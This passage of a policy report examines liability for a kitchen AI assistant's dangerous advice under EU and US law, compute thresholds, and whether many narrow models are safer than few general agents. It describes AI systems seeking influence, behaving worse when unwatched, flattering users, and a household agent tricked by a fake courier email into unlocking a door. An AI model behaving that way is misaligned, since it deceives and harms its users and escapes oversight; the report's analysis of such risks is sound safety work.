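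The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The AI must be intended to prevent or reduce a risk to people or property, and functions that only assist the user or add convenience don't count. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* warns that, under Commission guidance, a system can also be high-risk because of how it could realistically fail, whatever its stated purpose. The kitchen assistant only talks, so it probably isn't high-risk, but the same model probably would be if it decided when to shut off the gas to a cooker.

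Once its high-risk duties begin, the EU AI Act will require firms to share information about high-risk AI systems. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the provider of such a system must have a written agreement with its model supplier specifying what information and technical access the supplier will give. Makers of free software tools are exempt, but makers of general-purpose models are not, even if they give the model away. A firm that rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies it or turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The original provider must then tell that firm about the system's known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

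A warning about known failure modes is exactly what the retailer needed, but even then no such duty will cover a kitchen assistant.

### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The Digital Omnibus amendments to the EU AI Act took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendments postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that fall directly under the Act, such as medical devices and toys.

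Cars and aircraft follow their own safety laws, which are due to add similar requirements over time. The amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* moved machinery into this group. Until the Commission writes the AI requirements for machines, manufacturers may use standards made for the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* stresses that the general safety requirements for machinery still apply in full.

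### Who must pay in Europe?

The woman can't get compensation under the AI Act. She would turn to product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for damage from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. New EU rules cover products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 (European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*).

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or on a server. A digital service that a product needs for one of its functions counts as a component if the manufacturer supplies it or agrees to it. The directive therefore covers both the on-device and server parts of a hybrid assistant.

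The woman could claim from any of these firms:

- the retailer, because it put its name on the device and also because it imported it;
- the factory, as the actual manufacturer;
- the supplier, if its model was a defective component and made the device defective.

Each firm is liable to the claimant for the whole amount, so she can sue whichever is easiest to sue, probably the retailer. The retailer can then try to recover the money from the others. What each firm knew does not affect her claim, though it may affect how the firms share the cost.

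The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but she doesn't have to explain how the model works, and courts can order the firms to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the firm must then prove otherwise.

### Is bad advice a defective product?

Her claim is weaker than it would be if the device had caught fire, because under the directive's preamble, information, such as the content of media files and e-books, is not a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

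The retailer would argue that its assistant only provides information, as a newspaper does. The woman would reply that the assistant is software, that running it produced the advice, and that a safe design would have blocked an answer about mixing bleach. She has the better argument, because the preamble also says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. But no court has yet decided this under the new directive. If the device had turned on an oven by itself, there would be little doubt that the directive applied.

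### Updates and later changes

A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence fails if the defect came from software, an update or a related service within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Because the retailer runs the update channel, it can't avoid liability by arguing that the model went wrong after the sale, or that the device seemed safe by the standards of the day it was sold.

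The directive doesn't itself require anyone to supply updates, but it makes withholding a safety update expensive. If the woman had carelessly ignored an update that would have prevented the accident, a court could reduce her compensation. Under the directive, releasing a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective, so a firm has less reason to delay a correction for fear of lawsuits.

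A substantial modification, such as an update that gives the device a new purpose and a new hazard, legally makes the device a new product. If the retailer or someone acting with its consent makes the change, the retailer remains liable. An independent firm that changes the device and resells it becomes liable as its manufacturer, except for damage from parts the change did not affect.

Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market. Ordinary updates don't restart this period, but a substantial modification does. A refrigerator that lasts fifteen years may therefore spend its last five running a model for which nobody is liable under these rules.

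### Differences between countries

The directive takes effect through national laws. In a survey updated in August 2026, the law firm Covington (2025) listed only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted theirs. Germany and seven other countries had published bills. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there can't normally rely on the directive itself against a private company.

The national versions also differ on whether to keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. Most of the countries in the survey are keeping it, but Finland's draft does not include it. The defence should rarely help the maker of a kitchen assistant, because anyone can test the model's answers about bleach before the product goes on sale, even if scientists cannot predict every answer it will give.

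### The same accident in the United States

The United States has no general AI law like the European one. The Consumer Product Safety Commission covers household devices. Manufacturers, importers and retailers must normally report a serious hazard to the commission within 24 hours of learning about it. Cars and medical devices have their own regulators.

Compensation depends mostly on state law. In many states, a retailer that sells another firm's product as its own is liable as if it were the manufacturer. A component maker is generally liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker played a substantial part in fitting the component into a product that turned out to be defective.

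American courts have also struggled with whether product liability covers advice. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim against the publisher of a mushroom guide after two readers ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability case over a teenager's death go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI. The judge distinguished defects in the app's design from the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, so there was no final ruling. A missing safeguard against dangerous household advice looks more like a design defect than an idea, but an American victim would face the same argument as the German victim.

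State laws on frontier AI wouldn't help her. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers of these models that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same two thresholds for large developers.

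Training the kitchen assistant's base model took less than 1/270 of that compute. A 4-billion-parameter model would need about 4,200 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. If the base maker also trains frontier models, the laws cover those models but not the small one. The laws would partly cover a hybrid assistant that sends hard questions to a frontier model on a server, because they apply to the frontier model's developer.

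SB 53 also addresses a different scale of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If the same bad advice hurt sixty people in sixty different kitchens, that might not count as a single incident.

### Why compute thresholds lose sight of dispersed inference

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that rules based on training compute increasingly miss where a system's abilities come from. A developer can get more from a model by letting it reason for longer, connecting it to tools, or compressing it to run on consumer hardware. None of these needs another large training run, and the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and a since-revoked US order don't account for them.

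Counting the computation used for inference instead would not reveal the kitchen assistants. Suppose a million of them each answer 20 questions a day, using 500 tokens per answer. At about 8 billion operations per token, together they would take about 3,400 years to perform 10^26 operations. The work is also spread over a million homes, so an inspector at a data centre would see none of it.

Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 ways to govern AI during inference:

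| Purpose | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 6 | Counting tokens, identifying customers |
| Verification | 7 | Attesting which model ran, signing an agent's actions |
| Enforcement | 7 | Filtering answers, limiting requests, switching a model off |

Fifteen of them already use technology that large providers run commercially. But Ansari took the ratings from the hosted services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS. Ansari finds "no shared monitoring substrate at all" for an open-weight model that runs on someone's own machine with no network supervisor. On a hybrid device, monitoring covers only the requests that reach the server.

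Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards inside the model, even by accident, while a filter outside it may survive.

For local models, Ansari falls back on controlling the chips they run on. That may make sense for specialised data-centre chips, but it would be hard to justify for the ordinary chip in a kitchen gadget, which could just as easily have gone into a television.

A good defence of the thresholds is that lawmakers wrote them for catastrophic risks, and small models are still bad at long, difficult tasks. On this view, a law about frontier models need not cover a kitchen assistant, but the defence works only if some other law does.

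### Does product law already fill the gap?

If regulators can find the company that sold a million devices, they don't need to find the devices themselves. This works well in the invented case because the retailer has a German address and a brand to protect, controls the updates, and is responsible for the whole product, including the model.

Responsibility is harder to enforce when products are imported. The AI Act applies to providers outside the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, but an authority may have little power over a company with no European office. The liability directive deals with this by making the importer liable, along with any representative the manufacturer has appointed in the EU. If there is neither, a company that stores and dispatches the goods is liable. A shop becomes liable if it can't name a responsible firm in the EU, or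 its own supplier, within a month.

A gap in liability remains when a foreign seller posts a device straight to the buyer. Postal and parcel companies are exempt from liability. An online marketplace is liable only if it made the product look like its own, or like that of a trader under its control, and then failed to name a responsible firm. A buyer who wins a case against the foreign seller may still never receive any money.

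The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that puts it into a product is still liable for its defects. The retailer therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that the base model was free. It is less certain whether the base model's maker is exempt, because a company may give a model away to attract customers to its paid services, and supplying a free product can still be a commercial activity. If the owner installs a free model on a device without the manufacturer's involvement, there may be nobody to sue.

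The reply fails most clearly for business software. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used purely for work, and loss of private data. Financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy aren't grounds for a claim by themselves. A company whose invoice software pays the wrong supplier has to rely on its contract, which may limit compensation to the fees it paid.

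The AI Act answers part of this question, but its boundaries are unclear. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, Schnurr (2026) describes a company that gives all its employees a general assistant. If personnel staff use it to compare job applicants, the company may have turned an ordinary system into a high-risk one and become its provider. A strict reading of the Act would turn many companies that only bought an assistant into providers, while a loose one would leave applicants without the Act's protection.

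### Getting the warning to the right firm

Liability gives the retailer a reason to test its next product, but it doesn't tell the supplier's other customers that their devices have the same fault. A contract can. The retailer could require the supplier to:

- report any credible complaint about dangerous answers within three working days, whichever customer made it;
- name the exact base model and version, and announce changes before making them;
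- provide corrected models for as long as the retailer supports the device;
- cover the cost of accidents that its model causes.

The last promise is worth only as much as the supplier can pay, and a firm with 30 employees may not survive one large claim. The directive lets manufacturers agree with small software firms not to reclaim from those firms any compensation they have paid. Covington reports that the German and Slovak drafts omit this rule, and Germany considers it unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allows such agreements. No contract can reduce what the injured person receives.

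Each contract also covers only one link in the supply chain. The retailer can bargain with the supplier, but the supplier downloaded its base model from a website, under a licence that may include no guarantees. The base model's maker doesn't know that the supplier exists. It could still post a notice on the download page listing the affected versions, the kind of question that triggers the fault and any correction. Hundreds of firms could read the notice without the maker needing a list of them.

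Such notices help only firms that know what their products contain, so a model bill of materials should name the base model. Attackers can read the notices too, so when the fault is a security hole, the base maker could warn known manufacturers a few weeks before publishing. Other faults, such as a model giving dangerous advice about bleach, don't need that delay.

Some warnings have to reach firms that aren't customers of the company issuing them. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one company's AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another company's system uses that estimate to set how sensitive its alarms are afterwards. The first company improves its model with an update it had declared in advance. The second system may then perform worse, even though it hasn't changed, because its maker tested it with the old estimates. Only the hospital is certain to know that the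 two systems are connected, so its contracts should require notice of such changes early enough to retest the systems together.

Voluntary reporting will probably remain patchy, since a supplier that reports a fault risks losing a customer. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to report a security weakness in a component to whoever makes or maintains it. Lawmakers could extend that duty to dangerous behaviour, and also require a supplier that confirms a fault to tell every manufacturer it has sold the model to. In the kitchen assistant case, these rules would have required four emails two months before the accident.

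## Are many narrow models safer than a few general agents?

The bleach accident put one woman in hospital, and a few emails could have prevented it. Many AI safety researchers worry about much larger failures, in which people permanently lose control of AI. They disagree about whether society would be safer with many narrow models, most of them inside products, or with a few general agents that run on their providers' servers and pursue goals across many subjects.

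### The case for many limited systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that people could have the benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, without building an agent with broad goals. Developers would instead offer a growing range of services, such as translating a text, designing an engine, finding flaws in someone else's design or developing new services.

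Each service would have a limited task and limited time and resources. A translation system needs broad knowledge of the world, but acquiring money or preventing its own shutdown would not improve the translation. Developers could also have services check one another. Several might propose bridge designs while others looked for flaws, with no memory of earlier rounds. Drexler thinks collusion would be fragile under these conditions, provided the systems differ in knowledge and role. Variants of one base model may not differ enough for this to hold.

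The argument supports narrow tasks, not embedded models as such, because a limited service can also run in a data centre.

Drexler also warns that services could help criminals or please people while harming them, and that several connected services might begin to behave like an agent that nobody designed. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he conceded that language models had weakened part of his case. One model could now translate, write code and hold a conversation, so general agents looked easier to build than he had expected. He thought someone would probably build them, but still considered them riskier than equally capable groups of task-focused systems.

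In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend dispersed control for a different reason: resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They rank the parties that can control AI from most central to least: governments, model developers, application developers, deployers and end users. Resilience usually means exercising control at the lowest possible level.

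Narayanan and Kapoor's best argument is that a model lacks context. A model that writes a persuasive email can't determine whether the sender is a shop owner or a fraudster, so a safeguard inside the model will either obstruct honest users or miss the fraudster. A mail filter or a browser has more information about the attack and can stop it whoever wrote the email. They also warn that when many products rely on one model, an attacker can exploit the same weakness in all of them, as computer worms did with Windows in the 2000s.

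Control at the lowest level works only if the people there know enough to use it. A company with a security team can run a good mail filter, but the parents who bought the Kumma teddy bear had no easy way to find out what it might say. OpenAI, near the top of the ranking, cut off the model within days of a consumer group's tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their proposals, including open-weight releases, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course is difficult with open-weight models because nobody can recall the copies. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, objects that AI's effects may be gradual only at first. If so, policymakers could have less time to change course than they expected.

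### The case for a few general agents

Supporters of a few hosted systems can cite evidence that such systems are easier to oversee, since a provider can read requests and replace a faulty model for everyone at once. Inspectors can also examine ten systems far more thoroughly than ten thousand, and a large provider can afford tests that a lock maker can't.

These advantages last only while there are few capable systems. If comparable open-weight models appear within months, inspectors at the main providers will miss a growing share of what people do with AI. A provider's ability to read requests also depends on its contracts, as the arrangements between Anthropic and AWS show.

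*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the writer Gwern, compares tool AIs, which give answers and leave the action to people, with agent AIs, which act for themselves. Gwern predicts, without recommending it, that agents will win because they are more useful. If a decision takes five seconds of computing and five seconds of human approval, even infinitely fast software could only double the speed, while removing the person would remove that limit. An agent can also do anything a tool can, by giving an answer without acting on it, and it can learn more efficiently because it chooses which data to collect.

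Waymo already faces this pressure. After the San Francisco blackout, it changed its software so that its cars would send people fewer confirmation requests.

But the cars also show a limit to the argument, which concerns whether an AI acts, not how many jobs it can do. A robotaxi is an agent with one job. Competition could produce millions of narrow agents as easily as a few general ones, and it would put pressure on human review in either case. A company might still prefer a general agent to avoid maintaining many models, though small models can do routine work more cheaply. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them.

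Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of correlated failures, such as someone hacking a whole fleet of drones, could slow or even stop the adoption of agents. Policy could therefore make a difference, although the commercial pressure to adopt agents would remain.

### Losing control without a rogue agent

*What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a slow AI failure and a sudden one. Christiano thinks AI catastrophe will probably not look like one malicious system seizing power.

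In the slow failure, machine learning makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure. A bank can count complaints, but it can't easily measure whether its customers understand their loans. Its assistant could learn to reduce complaints by making it harder to complain. Similarly, a school's software could learn to raise test scores by drilling pupils on the test, and a police force's software could learn to reduce reported crime by discouraging victims from coming forward. Every figure would improve while the things people care about got worse. People would also find it harder to correct the problem, because much of their information would come from the same systems.

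In the recorded talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says that large numbers of fast, expert AI systems could make the world too complicated for humans to follow, so people might not notice problems. Someone who deploys an AI system now often has to understand the job well, but AI may take over deployment too.

The sudden failure involves systems that seek influence. Training might favour these systems by accident, since performing well is a good way to gain influence. They could behave acceptably for years, until a war, a natural disaster or a large outage disrupts several of them at once. Their failures would put other automated systems in unfamiliar conditions, and those would fail too. People who had forgotten how to do the work by hand could not stop the failures from spreading.

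The slow failure describes many narrow products well, because each manufacturer picks its own measure of success and nobody adds up the effects. But a few general agents can have the same problem. OpenAI attributed the flattering version of GPT-4o partly to training on users' thumbs-up ratings, a convenient measure of whether an answer helped.

Christiano's account is hard to test because it predicts that the usual figures will look good. These observations would help:

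| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Measures drift away from goals | Complaints fall while independent checks find more harm | Both improve for years |
| People can no longer take over | Restoring a service by hand takes longer each year | Regular drills succeed |
| Failures spread | A shock disables systems far beyond those it hit directly | Failures stay with the systems it hit |
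| Systems seek influence | Models behave worse when they appear to be unwatched | Hidden and open tests give the same results |

The bank could run the first check by phoning 1,000 random customers each year and asking them to explain their loan. If complaints halved while the share who could explain it fell from 70 to 50 per cent, that would be strong evidence that the bank's measure had drifted, because chance alone would almost never produce a fall that large.

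The robotaxi incidents make the spread of failures in Christiano's account more believable, but they provide little evidence about the rest of it. In San Francisco, one shock left many cars waiting for help. Most of them eventually drove on by themselves, and nothing suggests that the software was seeking influence.

### When safe systems interact

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear in a group of narrower agents. They call this a patchwork AGI. For example, a group of agents could produce a financial report that none of them could write alone. One would find company filings, another would extract the figures, a third would analyse them, and a coordinator would assemble the result.

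Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think AI will move in this direction because frontier models are too expensive for most tasks. Common communication standards already let agents find and use one another. A better coordinating program could then suddenly make a group much more capable, without anyone training a new model. Tests of the individual agents would not reveal the change, so the researchers want overseers to look for tasks that a group can do but no member can do alone.

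Limiting each service therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole system is limited, which is the weakest point in the argument that many narrow systems are safer. Drexler anticipated this problem but left it for further study.

Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a group could be easier to govern than one general agent. People can't easily read what happens inside a large model, but they can record and restrict the messages and payments that pass between agents. The paper proposes that every agent should have:

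- an identity tied to a legal owner;
- a record of its actions that nobody can alter;
- a deposit that it loses if it misbehaves.

Circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, would slow or halt activity when it rose suspiciously fast.

Someone has to run the market for these rules to work, and careful agents may lose business because safety checks make them slower and more expensive. The paper also calls for separating the market from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure. Products can't meet that condition, since a lock or a car is useful only if it acts on the world. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that high-risk sectors may need to test agents in a closed environment first. Manufacturers could test products that are likely to work together this way, but the products would still have to operate outside that environment afterward.

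Reid and colleagues studied the easier case, in which one organisation controls all the agents, and still found that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe. Their concerns include a shared base model and conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's mistakes. Suppose one agent misreads an invoice for €1,500 as €15,000. A second approves it because the first sounded confident, and a third pays it, so the records show three checks even though no agent read the invoice properly.

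A group can also cause harm when no agent makes a mistake. Suppose a million electric cars all start charging at midnight, when electricity is cheapest, and each draws 7 kilowatts for two hours. Together they would suddenly draw 7 gigawatts, about the output of seven large nuclear reactors. If they started at random times over six hours instead, the load would level off at about 2.3 gigawatts. Testing one car would not reveal the problem, and a carmaker has no reason to look for it unless the grid operator asks.

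### The Microsoft 365 outage

A Microsoft outage in November 2026 shows what can happen when many organisations depend on one supplier. Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed for many customers from 16:20 UTC on November 12 to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). Microsoft declared the incident over early on November 14.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the email outage to a hidden defect in Windows that made some of its network gateway servers freeze under heavy load. Three ordinary conditions coincided: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the email gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) reports that capacity had been cut by 14 per cent and that more than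 80 per cent of the affected gateway servers went down. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, explains that a system that should have contained the damage also failed.

An example shows why all three conditions were necessary. Suppose there are 100 gateways, peak email traffic needs the full capacity of 75 of them, and the defect freezes any gateway above 95 per cent load.

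| Conditions | Load on each gateway |
|---|---|
| Peak email traffic, all 100 gateways | 75% |
| The same traffic with 14 gateways out of service | 87% |
| Peak email plus Teams traffic worth 8 gateways, all 100 in service | 83% |
| Both kinds of traffic with 14 gateways out of service | 97% |

In the last case, a gateway freezes and its traffic moves to the other 85, which raises their load to 98 per cent. Healthy gateways would have handled that load, but more of these freeze, and soon none are left. Redistributing the traffic spreads the failure here, although it is a sensible response to one broken server.

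People in more than 70 countries reported problems during a Microsoft outage (Day, Anderson and Constantz, 2026, *Microsoft Says Services Fully Restored After Outage Roiled World*). Britain's National Health Service rescheduled some procedures, and some companies postponed their financial results. Many office workers went back to telephones and paper, so the old methods still worked for most of them, at least for a day.

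Howard (2026), in *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*, collected estimates of what insurers might pay:

| Source | Estimated insured loss |
|---|---|
| CyberCube, a risk analysis company | Probably under $100 million, at most $350 million |
| Morningstar DBRS, a credit rating agency | $300 million to $500 million |
| Acrisure, an insurance broker | $700 million |

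The full cost was probably much higher, because many insurance policies pay nothing for the first eight to twelve hours and cover only some failures at an outside supplier. Microsoft 365 has more than 450 million commercial users. If one in ten lost an hour of work worth $30, the lost work alone would come to $1.35 billion.

Microsoft said that AI agents did not cause the outage, so the outage is evidence about dependence on one supplier, not about how AI behaves. A faulty general agent might send millions of wrong messages before anyone noticed, which could do more damage than a mailbox that stops working.

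### Would local models have helped?

*Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that Microsoft's Copilot lost features that needed data from users' mailboxes. Moving Copilot's model onto a laptop would not have restored those features, because the gateways had failed, not the models. A language model on a laptop could have kept summarising files stored there, but it couldn't have fetched new email or delivered a reply.

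Companies that ran Exchange Server, the version for a customer's own machines, were unaffected. Their own mail systems protected them, not local AI. But they have to repair those systems themselves. In early 2021, attackers broke into tens of thousands of organisations through flaws in Exchange Server, while Exchange Online was not vulnerable. A company that wants protection from both problems could keep its email with a large provider and maintain a copy of recent messages and a second way to reach its customers.

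The outage also disrupted Intune, which administrators use to manage employees' devices. A central failure like this can leave embedded models running locally while their operator has no way to oversee or correct them.

### Comparing the risks

The two arrangements have different weaknesses, and neither is safer in every respect.

| Risk | Many embedded models | A few hosted agents | Safer at present |
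|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Weak models, but little supervision | Strong models, but the provider can filter and ban | Hosted, for as long as rival models lag behind |
| Loss of control | Little ability to plan, but no common off switch | One off switch, but more capable systems | Embedded, if their connections are limited |
| Accidents | Usually local, but can be physical | Can reach every customer at once | Depends on the product |
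| Speed of correction | Weeks or years, and some devices never | Usually hours or days | Hosted |
| Concentration of power | Many manufacturers, but few base models | A few companies decide for everyone | Embedded, though by less than it seems |

The hosted providers' advantage against misuse is temporary. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan call restrictions on powerful models brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint and open-weight models are only months behind. They would rather strengthen the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, though they admit that governments have done too little of this. The two approaches can work together, because a few months of restricted access give defenders time to repair their systems if someone funds the work.

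An AI system becomes harder to shut down as more people depend on it. Anthropic could disable two models for everyone in June 2026 because its customers had alternatives. If hospitals, banks and email all relied on one agent, a government that suspected it of deception might hesitate to stop it without proof. The Microsoft outage gives a rough idea of the damage one day without such a system might cause. Narrow models avoid this dilemma. A city can do without robotaxis for a week, for example.

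To prevent accidents, a manufacturer can often put a simple physical limit on a product with one job. A general agent has no equally simple limit on what it may write or buy. But a factory robot can crush someone's hand, which a hosted agent that only gives advice can't do.

Slower repairs can outweigh the benefit of spreading the risk across many suppliers. Suppose a million people use AI, and every supplier has one serious fault a year that affects all its customers. A single hosted provider that takes three days to fix its fault exposes people for a total of 3 million person-days a year. Ten manufacturers with 100,000 customers each, which take 30 days, expose people for 30 million. Fewer people are usually at risk at the same time, but the total is ten times as high. The smaller manufacturers would be safer only if the harm grew much faster than the number of people affected, as it does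 when stopped robotaxis block ambulances.

Hosted providers can also be slow to deploy repairs. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026) quotes an internal memo in which a Microsoft executive wrote that a different urgent repair took five to six days to reach all of Microsoft's servers. The company now aims to resolve such incidents worldwide within an hour.

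Narrow products can concentrate power too. Drexler pointed out that self-driving cars learn centrally from the experience of the whole fleet. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in a million hours of driving. A company with 100,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would encounter it about once a day, and a rival with 1,000 such cars about once every 100 days. The larger company's cars improve faster, which attracts more passengers and pays for more cars. Cities could end up with one robotaxi company even though every car runs its own model.

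### When general agents direct embedded models

The most likely future combines the two arrangements. A person would give instructions to a general agent on a server, and the agent would use the narrow models in the person's lock, car, oven and heating system. Drexler's services would still exist, but the general agent would decide which ones to use.

Suppose a household's agent can read email and open the front door for deliveries. A thief posing as a courier emails to ask that the door be open at three o'clock. The agent mistakes the email for a real delivery notice and sends the command, and the lock opens because the command comes from an authorised account. The lock's face recognition works correctly, but the command bypasses it. The lock's manufacturer and the agent's provider each tested their own product, but perhaps nobody tested the two together.

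Using devices from many brands gives little protection when one agent controls them all. If an agent manages heating in ten million homes and misreads a weather forecast, it can send the same bad instruction to every brand of heat pump. The provider can correct the agent within hours, but a fault in the heat pumps' own software may take months to repair. A failure involving both could therefore spread as widely as one in a hosted system and take as long to fix as one in an embedded system.

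It could also have the strengths of both, if each device enforces limits that the agent can't change. The heat pump can keep the house from falling below 12 degrees, and the lock can require a code from the owner before it opens for a stranger. The agent can detect problems that no single device would, such as an oven still on after everyone has left.

Permission to use a device should cover only what the agent needs, and it should expire. The agent and the device also need to record each request under the same number, as other hybrid products do.

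Circuit breakers suit this arrangement well. If agents normally open 1,000 doors a minute across a lock maker's fleet, the maker could pause remote opening when the rate reaches 5,000. That would stop a mass attack but not the thief with the fake delivery notice, who needs only one door. A circuit breaker also has to keep essential functions running, because switching off the heating in January could do more harm than the fault.

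The most important safeguard is that people can use and repair the home's devices without the agent. Manufacturers can check this by disconnecting the agent. Residents should still be able to get in, cook and keep warm, and the lock maker should still be able to send a repair. If people can reach the lock only through the agent, a fault in the agent also blocks those who need to correct it.
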